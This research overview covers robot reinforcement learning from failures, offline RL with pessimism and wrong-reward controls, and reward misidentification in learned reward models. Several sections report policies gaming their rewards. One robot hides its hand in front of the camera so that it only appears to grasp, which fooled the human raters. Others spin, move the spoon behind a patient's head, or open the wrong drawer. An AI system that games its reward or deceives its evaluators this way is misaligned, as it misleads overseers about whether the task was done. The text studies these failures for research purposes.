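Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, report that learning from failures can match or beat learning from expert demonstrations. They collected attempts by a random policy, and people with a basic understanding of the tasks judged which ones were failures. A discriminator then learned to distinguish the robot's behavior from these failures, and the robot received more reward for behaving differently. A random policy has no aim, unlike a person whose demonstration fails, so the robot can learn from these failures only what to move away from.

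The tests used six simulated control tasks, with ten runs per method. GAIL and POfD are methods that learn from expert demonstrations, and PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The average returns were:

| Task | PPO with failures | GAIL | POfD | PPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,350 | 67 | 377 | 1,697 |
| Hopper | 3,488 | 3,571 | 3,378 | 2,413 |
| Humanoid | 5,595 | 652 | 3,018 | 559 |
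| Walker2D | 4,944 | 3,039 | 3,366 | 3,123 |
| HumanoidStandup | 94,601 | 93,214 | 92,883 | 125,179 |
| Pendulum | −1,008 | −879 | −960 | −1,267 |

The failures helped a great deal with Humanoid and Walker2D. On HalfCheetah and HumanoidStandup, PPO did better without them.

These robots did not learn from failures alone, though. The first part of their reward was

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \lambda_1 \log D(s,a)$$

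wherever the task reward r was available, and only the second term elsewhere. Here D measures how much the behavior differs from the failures. "Failures alone" therefore means that the method needed no demonstrations, and the task reward could still supply information about the goal. Wu and Cao report no test without it, so their results can't show whether the failures would have been enough.

The hidden reward for survival may also have contributed, because the full reward includes another term that is positive at every step, and falling ends the attempt in Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid. In the standard version of Humanoid, staying upright earns 5 points per step, or 5,000 over a full 1,000-step attempt, so a robot could get most of the 5,595 points by not falling over. Repeating the experiment with a discriminator that always gives the same output, like the one Kostrikov and colleagues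 used, would show how much the failures contributed.

### When is avoiding failure enough?

Punishing failure is enough when almost any way of avoiding failure also accomplishes the task. If people want a legged robot to stay on its feet, a penalty for falling captures almost the whole task. But if they want it to walk to the door, the robot can avoid the penalty by standing still.

The mug task is much further from this condition. On a table with 100 cells, the mug can avoid the floor in 101 ways, because it can end up on any of the cells or the arm can never pick it up. Only one of these is the intended goal. Penalizing idleness removes one of the others. The designers could remove the remaining 99 by penalizing every wrong cell, but then they would have to specify the right one, and the failure signal would contain the goal.

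## Does offline reinforcement learning learn from the reward or from which attempts were recorded?

In offline reinforcement learning, a robot trains on a fixed set of recorded attempts instead of collecting new ones as it practices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, points out that a robot can't safely crash thousands of times, which makes offline training appealing. But someone has to decide which attempts to record, when to stop each one and which ones to keep. Those decisions can shape the robot's behavior as much as the reward does.

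### Joining parts of different attempts

Suppose the recordings contain two kinds of attempt. In some, the arm picks up the mug from the table, holds it in the air and then drops it. In others, a person has already put the mug in the gripper, and the arm sets it down on the coaster. The arm never moves the mug all the way from the table to the coaster in a single attempt. The reward is 1 for a mug on the coaster and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9.

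Offline reinforcement learning can still find the whole route, because it updates its estimate of each recorded action with

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where s′ is the state that followed and the maximum is over the actions available there. Setting the mug down is worth 1. Picking it up leads to a state in which the best action is worth 1, so picking it up is worth 0.9, even though every attempt that began this way failed. The resulting policy picks up the mug and puts it on the coaster. Researchers call this *stitching*. A cloned policy would pick up the mug too, but it would then drop it about as often as the recordings do.

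Stitching therefore uses the good opening of a failed attempt without relabeling the attempt. But it needs at least one recording of the rewarded ending, because otherwise every value is 0 and all ways of joining the attempts score the same.

### Why the method needs pessimism

The maximum in the formula also covers actions that nobody recorded. Suppose the network has never seen the arm throw the mug and happens to estimate the value of throwing at 3. The maximum selects that estimate, so the estimated value of picking up the mug becomes 2.7, and the error spreads to earlier steps. A practicing robot would correct the estimate after throwing the mug and getting no reward, but a robot that learns only from recordings can't test it.

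*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment in which standard off-policy algorithms, trained on a fixed dataset, did worse than the policy that collected the data, even when that policy was mediocre. The gap widened as the dataset grew.

The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means assigning low value to actions that the recordings do not cover. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a penalty on the estimate:

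$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) + \hat{P}\hat{V}(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a)$$

The first two terms estimate the immediate reward and the value of what follows. The penalty Γ grows with the uncertainty about that state and action. A simple choice is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action occurs in the recordings. If the arm set the mug down 25 times, the penalty is 0.2 and the estimate falls from 1 to 0.8. The recordings contain no throws, so throwing the mug gets the lowest possible value, and the robot sets the mug down.

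The situations and actions that occur in the recordings are the *data support*. A pessimistic robot tends to stay inside it, even when there is something better outside. Pessimism also means the recordings don't have to cover everything. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a pessimistic algorithm can perform about as well as any policy that the data cover well.

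### The case against simply copying

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong et al., 2022) gives two main reasons to expect offline reinforcement learning to do better than cloning. One is that many tasks have only a few critical moments. A robot arm can approach a mug from many directions, but only a few ways of closing the gripper will hold it. The reward lets the robot settle quickly on any approach that is good enough, while a cloned policy has to reproduce the demonstrator's approach in detail.

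The other reason is that imperfect recordings include a wider range of situations. An expert's recordings stay within a narrow range and don't show how to get back to it after a mistake. Under certain conditions on coverage, the bound on offline reinforcement learning's error grows in proportion to the square root of the task's length, while the bound for cloning expert data grows in proportion to the length itself. If a task were four times as long, the first bound would double and the second would quadruple.

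Kumar and colleagues tested this with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the value of actions outside the data. The noisy data came from scripted controllers with added noise and included failed attempts. All the datasets for a task were the same size, and the figures are success rates:

| Manipulation task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
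| Open, then grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, then grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick and place, open, then grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The last two columns are the most relevant to learning from failure because they compare the same algorithm on different data, and it did far better with the imperfect data. But CQL's advantage over cloning depended on careful tuning. Without it, CQL on expert data succeeded 12.3% to 22.8% of the time, about as often as cloning. On human demonstrations with a simulated hand, tuned CQL did better than cloning at hammering (78.1% against 71.0%) but worse at opening a door (79.1% against 86.3%).

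A later comparison also had mixed results. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) compared cloning with implicit Q-learning (IQL), another common offline method, on data from many kinds of robot. The two were equal on one expert dataset. On two datasets that were 70% suboptimal, IQL scored higher than cloning on one (36.6 to 30.5) and lower on the other (38.7 to 41.4). The paper concludes that offline reinforcement learning is better on suboptimal data, but only one of these two results supports that.

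Most large-scale robot control is still based on cloning and other imitation learning, according to Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*. (Some large robot models do alternate between offline training and collecting new attempts.)

### What happens when the reward is wrong?

If an offline method improves on its data because of the reward, then a wrong reward should ruin the result. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) tested this by keeping the recorded movements and replacing the rewards with zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed.

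They trained about 16,000 agents in simulation on 15 locomotion datasets and 15 manipulation tasks, using five algorithms. Two of these, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. CQL and IQL are popular in practice. The Decision Transformer is closer to cloning, since it imitates recorded actions given a requested return, and it has no pessimism setting.

The locomotion data come from D4RL, a standard benchmark on which 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. ATAC's results on five of the datasets show the range of outcomes:

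| Recorded attempts | Their average | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2D, expert | 107.1 | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, one mediocre policy | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
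| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

Surprisingly, Hopper, the one-legged robot in the top row, scored higher after training on any of the wrong rewards than after training on the true one. The true reward is higher when the robot stays upright and moves forward, so the negated reward penalizes both, but the robot trained on it still learned to do both. The recorded attempts lasted 457 steps on average before the robot fell. After training on zero rewards, the robot stayed up for essentially the full 1,000 steps, compared with 808 after training on the true reward.

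### A key and a field of lava

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a five-by-five grid in which an agent has 20 steps to reach a key. The true reward is +1 for the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for other actions. In 100 of the dataset's 500 attempts, the agent takes the best route to the key, and in the other 400 it walks into the lava.

Only successful attempts are recorded at full length. An attempt ends early if the agent touches lava or fails to reach the key in time, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there until the end.

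Cloning copies the most common behavior and walks into the lava, for a return of −1.19. A simple pessimistic algorithm reaches the key, for the best possible return of 0.92. It does so whether it is trained with the true reward, zeros, random numbers or the negated reward, which rewards the agent for touching lava.

Suppose the algorithm assigns −10 to any state with no recorded continuation. Under the negated reward, touching the lava earns +1, but the recording stops there, so that route is worth about 1 − 10 = −9. Reaching the key earns −1, and the recording continues to the end, so that route is worth about −1. The agent picks the key because only that route is recorded to the end.

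The reward contained no useful information about the key in three of these four cases. The information came from the rule for ending attempts, and the people who wrote that rule knew the key was the goal.

### The hidden constraint

The theory behind this treats pessimism as a constraint that nobody wrote into the algorithm. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c} \le 0$$

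where r̃ is the reward in the dataset, right or wrong, and V is the expected discounted sum under policy π. The cost c is 1 for any state and action outside the data support and 0 inside it, so the constraint means that the robot must never leave the support.

The proof relies on the fact that a pessimistic algorithm has to do well under every reward that agrees with r̃ on the recorded steps, whatever its values elsewhere. One such reward has a huge penalty for everything unrecorded, and a policy can do well under it only by staying inside the support. Li and colleagues call this tendency a *survival instinct*. Staying inside the support requires looking ahead, which cloning doesn't do. The cloned agent in the grid took only recorded actions, and they led it to a place where the recordings stopped.

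Staying inside the support is useful only if the recordings are of the right kind. The paper calls a dataset 1/ε-*positively biased* for a set of possible rewards if

$$\max_{\tilde r}\ \max_{\pi \in \Pi(\tilde r,\,\delta)} \big[V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\pi}\big] \le \epsilon + O(\delta)$$

Here r is the true reward, π* is the best policy for it, and Π(r̃, δ) contains the policies that solve the constrained problem to within δ. The left side is the worst shortfall that any of the possible rewards could cause. If ε is small, every policy that satisfies the constraint and does well under any of those rewards does nearly as well as π* under the true reward.

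The main theorem combines the two ideas. Suppose the algorithm is pessimistic enough, and the data are positively biased and cover the actions of a best policy. Then the robot will do nearly as well as it can under the true reward, whichever of the possible rewards it trained on, and will rarely leave the data support.

Expert recordings are positively biased because an agent can stay within the recorded behavior only by imitating the expert. Recordings can also be positively biased if longer attempts are better, even when every attempt is poor. This explains the result in Hopper, where recordings end when the robot falls.

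But the definition includes the true reward, so a dataset can be positively biased for one goal and not for another. Recordings of an arm that always puts mugs on the coaster would make up for a bad reward if people want them there, but would be useless or even harmful if people want the mugs on the shelf.

### Where the wrong rewards failed

The method needed a good reward when the recordings included several ways to survive. HalfCheetah is a simulated runner whose attempts always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate their quality. With a wrong reward, the algorithms at best did about as well as cloning in most cases.

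The mixture of mediocre and expert HalfCheetah attempts is the clearest example. ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and 41.0 with the negated one. The mediocre attempts alone average 40.7, so the robot trained with the negated reward seems to have learned from them. Because both halves of the data were equally safe to imitate, the reward determined which one the robot followed.

The Hopper data from many policies may most closely match a robot's own failures, because they contain attempts that a policy made while it was still learning. All three wrong rewards lowered ATAC's score there by at least 24 points. PSPI's score fell further, from 101.4 to 31.0 with the negated reward, yet its robot stayed up for all 1,000 steps in both cases.

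A Hopper that stands still for 1,000 steps earns 1,000 points for staying upright, which is about 31 on this scale. PSPI's robot had apparently learned to stand still, which is almost purely failure avoidance. The data support was enough to teach it not to fall, but moving forward depended on the reward.

More varied data can therefore make a robot more dependent on a correct reward. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found that offline reinforcement learning did well on scheduling problems when trained on broad, random solutions. The advantage shrank or reversed when the attempts were incomplete or the reward did not match the objective.

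The algorithms also differed in robustness. With wrong rewards, CQL failed almost completely on most of the Walker2D data. On the attempts of one mediocre policy, it scored 2.0 with zero rewards and 81.4 with the true reward. The wrong reward may not have caused this drop, because Li and colleagues also removed the steps in which the robot fell before training on wrong rewards. When they removed those steps but kept the true reward, CQL scored 2.1. This change also made IQL do much worse on several datasets, but it largely didn't affect ATAC and PSPI, so their results are better evidence about the effect of the reward.

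The Decision Transformer scored between 62.4 and 63.5 on the mediocre Hopper data, whichever reward it was trained with. A method that doesn't maximize reward is less affected by a wrong one, so these scores aren't evidence of a survival instinct.

### How success stayed in the manipulation data

The manipulation tasks come from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated arm pushes objects, opens drawers and so on. Each dataset had 110 attempts, and the tests used 50 new goals per run that were not in the data. ATAC's success rates on five of the tasks were:

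| Task | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 58% | 82% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Reach a point | 59% | 86% | 81% | 83% | 81% |
| Push an object | 19% | 48% | 48% | 34% | 27% |
| Pick and place | 15% | 38% | 35% | 35% | 24% |
| Open a drawer | 88% | 72% | 35% | 41% | 69% |

A robot arm trained on the negated true reward inserted the peg 92% of the time, at goals that were not in its training data. Judged by its behavior, it pursued the intended goal. It can't have learned that from the negated reward, so the information must have come from another source.

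Much of it probably came from a flag. The researchers changed Meta-World so that an attempt ended when the arm succeeded, and they marked the last state as terminal. Unsuccessful attempts ran for 500 steps and timed out. Replacing the rewards left these markers in place, so the data still showed which attempts had succeeded. (Ending an attempt can act as a hidden reward even without pessimism.)

This signal can be strong enough to outweigh a reward that favors failure. In these experiments, the discount factor was 0.998 and the lowest value that training allowed was −1,000. Suppose the negated reward gives a failing arm the maximum of 1 point per step, and pessimism assigns the lowest value to the state where the recording times out. Discounted to the start, the 500 steps are worth 316.2 and the final state −367.5, for a total of −51.3. An arm that succeeds after 100 steps receives at most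 90.7, but the terminal flag prevents any later penalty, so success has the higher value.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the original Meta-World data, without the flag, would generally have no positive bias, because all attempts would be equally long. They do not report the same experiment without the flag, which would show how much of the success rate depended on it.

The tuning also used knowledge of the true task. For each dataset and each reward, the researchers tried up to four settings, most of which controlled the degree of pessimism, and kept the one that performed best on the real task. On the mediocre Hopper data, the chosen ATAC setting was 10 for the true reward, 100 for zero and random rewards, and 1 for the negated reward. Someone with only a wrong reward would need another measure of success to choose settings this way.

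### The failures came from a script

The arm in these experiments learned from a scripted controller's attempts, not from its own failures. For each task, the controller made 10 attempts without added noise and 100 with random noise added to its actions. It was scripted for the correct goal in all 110, and the noise only made its actions less accurate.

This probably makes the recordings easier to learn from. Park and Levine found that earlier scripted policies, unlike people, tend to produce actions that sit at the limits of their range or are spread too evenly. A robot's own failures can differ in another way, because a flawed policy can repeat the same mistake. If an arm always stalls just above the coaster, the recordings will contain many examples of stalling, and pessimism will not discourage it.

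*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) uses data closer to the learner's own mistakes. To match the failures that are likely during later practice, it runs the robot's pretrained policy in simulation with some added noise and collects the attempts that fail. It then trains a world model on those failures.

### Keeping failures in or leaving them out

Removing failed attempts from a dataset can itself teach a robot to avoid failure. If no recording shows a mug on the floor, dropping the mug takes the robot into a state the data doesn't cover, and a pessimistic algorithm discourages that even without a penalty in the reward. If the drops stay in the data, pessimism no longer discourages them, so the reward has to penalize them.

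This is why the researchers removed the falls from the Hopper and Walker2D data. If falls had been marked with the kind of terminal flag that helped the arm in Meta-World, lying on the ground would have looked like a state the walking robots could stay in forever, and they would have learned that falling was safe.

They also tested the idea on 16 safety tasks by deleting every step that broke a safety rule and running ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, one of them right at the limit. The best specialized method for each task, trained on the full data, stayed within it on seven. On four tasks that involved circling, ATAC's cost was about 2.8 to 6 times the limit. Deleting failures works only if the remaining recordings contain a safe way to carry on. Even then, deleting the steps where the robot drops a mug, like penalizing them, gives it no reason to prefer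 the coaster to the shelf.

### When the recordings work against the goal

Li and colleagues warn that a dataset can also be biased against what the user intends, in which case even the right reward would fail to produce the right behavior. Suppose the coaster is next to a laptop, and a nervous operator stops most attempts as soon as the mug gets near the laptop but lets attempts run to the end when the arm holds the mug in the air. A robot trained with a pessimistic algorithm may learn to hold the mug in the air, even though the reward is 1 for putting it on the coaster and 0 for everything else.

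This is consistent with the paper's claim that a correct reward is sufficient without positive bias, because that claim assumes the data cover a best policy, and the operator has removed most or all of that coverage. Adding reward labels to the existing recordings would not restore it. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) analyzes datasets in which only some steps have reward labels, and part of its error bound depends only on the recorded steps, however many have labels.

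Some designers deliberately derive the reward from the recordings. *SR-Reward* (2025) computes a reward from how often a demonstrator visited each state and lowers it for states outside the demonstrations. A robot trained this way needs no description of the task, but it learns about the goal only from the chosen demonstrator.

### Training with wrong rewards as a control

Since a high score can come from the reward or from the recordings, Li and colleagues propose training with wrong rewards as a routine control. They also turn the results into an estimate of the positive bias:

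$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\ 0\}}$$

Here Ĵ* is an estimate of the best possible score, and each J is the score on the true task after training with that wrong reward. With 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give 100/8.5 ≈ 11.8 for the mediocre Hopper data and 100/59 ≈ 1.7 for the mixed HalfCheetah data. The ratio is infinite if even the worst result reaches 100.

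Part of the effect was already known. Shin, Dragan and Brown found that offline algorithms did surprisingly well on many D4RL tasks with zero or constant rewards (*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2023). Performance dropped significantly in a maze where the recorded agent had traveled to random locations, which fits the later finding about varied data. An earlier version of the paper, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), shows that one of the four algorithms tested becomes plain cloning when every reward is zero, so good results on expert data are unsurprising.

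*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) found similar robustness outside robotics, in a glucose controller trained on patients' preferences. The researchers replaced labels with their negatives, and performance deteriorated significantly only when all the labels were wrong. The paper suggests pessimism as a possible cause of this robustness but does not isolate its effect.

Testing only one kind of wrong reward can mislead. Training with every reward set to zero shows how well the robot can do from the recordings alone, while training with the reward negated shows whether the reward can change its behavior. On the mixed HalfCheetah data, CQL scored 75.2 with the true reward and 81.2 with zeros, which suggests that the reward contributed nothing. But it scored 42.4 with the negated reward, so the reward clearly could change the behavior.

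The most direct way to run the control on a robot that trains on its own failed attempts would be to swap the success and failure labels. The designers would also have to remove terminal flags, cut all attempts to the same length and choose the training settings without looking at the true score. If the robot still put the mug on the coaster as often as before, it would not have learned this from the labels on its failures.

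## Why can a reward model tell success from failure and still reward the wrong thing?

Offline training needs a reward for the recorded attempts. A simulator can check whether a mug is on a coaster, but nobody has a formula for a neatly folded towel or a comfortable way of feeding a patient. For tasks like these, designers can train a *reward model*, a network that learns from human or automatic judgments to score behavior, and then train the policy on its scores.

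*Reward misidentification* occurs when a reward model accurately predicts held-out judgments, but a policy that optimizes its reward behaves poorly. For example, the model might sort new recordings into better and worse with 97% accuracy, yet the resulting policy may still fail most of the time.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People often find it easier to pick the better of two attempts than to demonstrate a task or give it a numerical score. The usual way to turn their choices into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers attempt B to attempt A as

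$$P(\tau_B \succ \tau_A) = \frac{e^{r(\tau_B)}}{e^{r(\tau_A)} + e^{r(\tau_B)}}$$

where r(τ) is the sum of the rewards that the network assigns to the steps of an attempt. If a mug on the coaster scores 2 in total and a mug on the floor scores 0, the predicted probability that people prefer the coaster is e²/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.88. With scores of 4 and 0, it is 0.98. Training adjusts the network until the choices that people actually made are as probable as possible.

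The training data shows which of two attempts was better, but not why. The reward model can use any difference between them to predict which was preferred, and many reward functions can fit the same comparisons.

The human choices that a reward model learns from can also be wrong. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on human comparisons of short videos. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. This fooled the people comparing the videos, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still have rewarded the behavior.

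### Three arms and 52,326 comparisons

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) removed human error by having a program make the comparisons from a known true reward. They used three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

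For each task they collected 324 attempts and compared every possible pair, which gives 52,326 comparisons. The attempts did not come from the policy that would later learn from the reward. They came from an expert policy that took random actions some of the time, at rates from 0% to 100%. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one, for a million steps each:

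| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the failing policy an average score of 45.0 and the successful policy 3.4. It also scored the failing policy higher on the other tasks. The failing policies had therefore done well by the reward they trained on, so bad luck in policy training can't explain the gap.

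The reaching arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. On the test recordings, the reward model had correctly scored a folded arm below one that touched the target. But speed correlated weakly with reward in the training data, and the model gave it a small positive weight. Under the new policy, the arm moved far faster than in any of the recordings, fast enough for even that small weight to produce a large reward.

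### The spoon behind the head

The feeding robot moved the spoon toward the patient's mouth and then past it, even behind the head. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, whichever side the spoon is on. Tien and colleagues found that the learned reward instead depended on the signed difference between their positions, so it kept rising after the spoon had passed the mouth.

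Suppose d is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimeters, with negative values behind it. The true reward is −|d|, and the learned reward is −d. At 30 cm in front, both are −30, and at the mouth both are 0. At 20 cm behind the mouth, the true reward is −20 but the learned one is +20. In most recorded attempts, the spoon approached from the front, where the two formulas agree.

Testing the reward model on held-out attempts from the same source would do little to expose such an error. If 2 attempts in 100 ended behind the head, about 4% of random pairs would include at least one of them. A model that got all of those pairs wrong and the rest right would still be 96% accurate on the test. An error lowers test accuracy only in proportion to how often it comes up in the recordings, but training moves a policy toward whatever behavior the model scores highest, even if that score is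 wrong and the behavior is rare in the recordings.

The model had also seen less than the number of comparisons suggests, since all 52,326 involve the same 324 attempts. More data helped with feeding, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with the full set, but success in the scratching task never rose above 1.3%. In that task, the arm turned its last section in circles near the itch because the model had given too much weight to the commands for two of the arm's joints.

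Reward learning worked better in another test, which used a simulated runner. The runner's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model received as an input, and with enough comparisons the learned reward roughly matched the true one. Reward misidentification is therefore not inevitable, and it seems less likely when the reward depends on a single quantity in the model's input.

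### What made the learned rewards worse

Irrelevant inputs greatly reduced performance in the reaching task. The true reward there depends on the distance to the target and the effort of the motors, but the model also received the joint angles and speeds. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs that Tien and colleagues removed. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading input was the position difference, which the reward needs.

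Using a larger network did not reliably fix the problem either. In one comparison, the larger reward model matched the true reward more closely than the smaller one on the recorded attempts, but less closely on the new policy's attempts.

Noise in the judgments had a similar effect. The researchers simulated people who choose with some randomness, give less weight to the early part of an attempt, skip pairs in which both attempts are bad, or pick the wrong attempt 10% of the time. The policies did much worse, but the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. For two of these simulated people, it was at least as high as with perfect judgments. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behavior than another with 98.5%, so choosing between them by validation accuracy would have selected the worse one.

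When the reward model could observe everything the judgments depended on, including the food particles, the feeding policy succeeded 97.3% of the time. Without information about the particles, success fell to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without information about the food. The robot therefore did not need to see the food to do the task, as long as the reward could register a spill. A real robot's camera may likewise be good enough to control the arm but too poor to judge the result.

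### Attempts at a cure

In the scratching task, more comparisons, a larger network, perfect judgments, full information and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a policy that could scratch. A proper scratch requires touching the right spot, moving far enough from the previous point of contact and not pressing too hard. The model received all the measurements needed to recognize a scratch but didn't learn to combine them. Performance improved drastically when the researchers added an input that directly indicated "scratched", but that meant a person had written most of the goal into the model's inputs.

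Since the policies went wrong by leaving the range of the recorded attempts, an obvious remedy is to penalize them for doing so. Tien and colleagues trained another network to distinguish recorded behavior from new behavior and subtracted a penalty based on its output. They tried four strengths of penalty, and none of them helped. The policy apparently learned to exploit the second network too. (Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning has a similar aim, but here the policy was free to practice, and nobody updated the second network as its behavior changed.)

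Another experiment comes closest to a robot learning from its own failures. In each round, Tien and colleagues took ten attempts by the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the older recordings, and briefly retrained both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly. This is surprising, because one would expect the model to improve once someone marks an attempt with the spoon behind the head as worse than feeding. But each round added only ten attempts, and the researchers call the experiment preliminary. It shows that adding the learner's own attempts is not automatically enough, though a more thorough version might well do better.

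All of these failures start with a wrong reward. A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is a separate problem.

### Still water

A fixed set of recordings can mislead a reward model. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) gives an example in which an agent carries a glass of water across a small grid to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success. A reward model may then learn to reward still water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere.

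The paper's remedy, IMPEC, has people place each attempt in a single ranking from best to worse instead of judging unrelated pairs. Finding an attempt's place among 64 others takes only about six comparisons and settles its order relative to all 64. The method also picks the attempt whose rank should reduce the model's uncertainty the most.

On a version of the task with dangerous lava cells, the average return was 17.7 with IMPEC, up from 8.7 with ordinary comparisons. The main difference was how often the reward model relied on the wrong feature. This happened in a fair share of the five runs with the other methods, while IMPEC's results varied much less. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, and every method did badly on one of the six tasks. They also expect IMPEC to be sensitive to mistaken judgments, since one wrong answer can misrank an attempt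 against many others.

Choosing better comparisons can't add information that the recordings lack. If no recorded agent stopped away from the goal, "still water" and "at the goal" would produce the same ranking. In another task, obstacles sometimes block the agent at random places. The researchers included this task because these interruptions give the model a chance to learn that still water isn't the goal.

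### Vision-language models as judges

Tien and colleagues trained a small network for each task, with exact measurements such as joint angles as input. Newer reward models are mostly vision-language models that take a video and an instruction as input and can score any task. Their pretraining covers everyday things such as mugs and mouths before they are given any robot video, which should protect them from the crudest mistakes.

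Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, provide the best evidence that accuracy does matter. In three simulated tasks, they trained policies with reward models of varying quality and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the policy's performance. They then used their own reward model, which grades attempts from 1 to 5, on a physical arm:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
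|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure is a success rate over 20 trials. The order matches the two models' accuracy on a benchmark of 2,831 attempts, where RoboReward's grades were off by 0.67 on average and Gemini's by 0.91.

This result can be reconciled with the earlier ones. A correlation across good and bad models shows that accuracy usually helps, but a particular accurate model may still be unsafe to optimize. The policies also differed in how freely they could change. Lee and colleagues started from a policy trained on demonstrations and adjusted only the random noise that it turns into actions, which probably kept its behavior close to what it had learned, while a policy trained from scratch can discover spinning.

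### The wrong drawer

A robot that stays close to familiar behavior can still exploit its reward model. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found that the reward model RoboReward often gave its highest grade when a robot picked up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake during training. On one task, their robot's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer, their own reward model.

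Robometer turned out to have the same weakness. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using Robometer's estimate of the probability of success as the reward. They then ran the policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials per row:

| Reward | Simulation: middle drawer opened | Simulation: wrong drawer opened | Physical arm: middle drawer | Physical arm: wrong drawer |
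|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Given a random success and a random failure, the reward model, Robometer, scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure is higher because in most failures the arm achieves very little, which makes them easy to recognize. The success rate improved steadily, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

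In related experiments, the success test in Robometer's published training method accepted 89% of wrong-drawer attempts but only 73% of real successes.

### Why both outcomes grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximizes the reward but also penalizes the policy for moving away from its original behavior, the best policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

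where a smaller β allows a larger change. Every attempt becomes more or less common depending on its score relative to the others.

Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt received the average score of its kind and β were 0.5, successes would rise from roughly 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%, while other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. The measured rates after training were about 27% for successes and 25% for wrong-drawer attempts.

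The reward model can therefore reinforce opening the wrong drawer even if it scores the right one higher. The wrong drawer only has to outscore the attempts it replaces, and a clumsy robot makes many low-scoring attempts. If wrong drawers get the highest scores of all, strong optimization eventually replaces successes with them. This happened in two of the researchers' runs, where the success rate fell.

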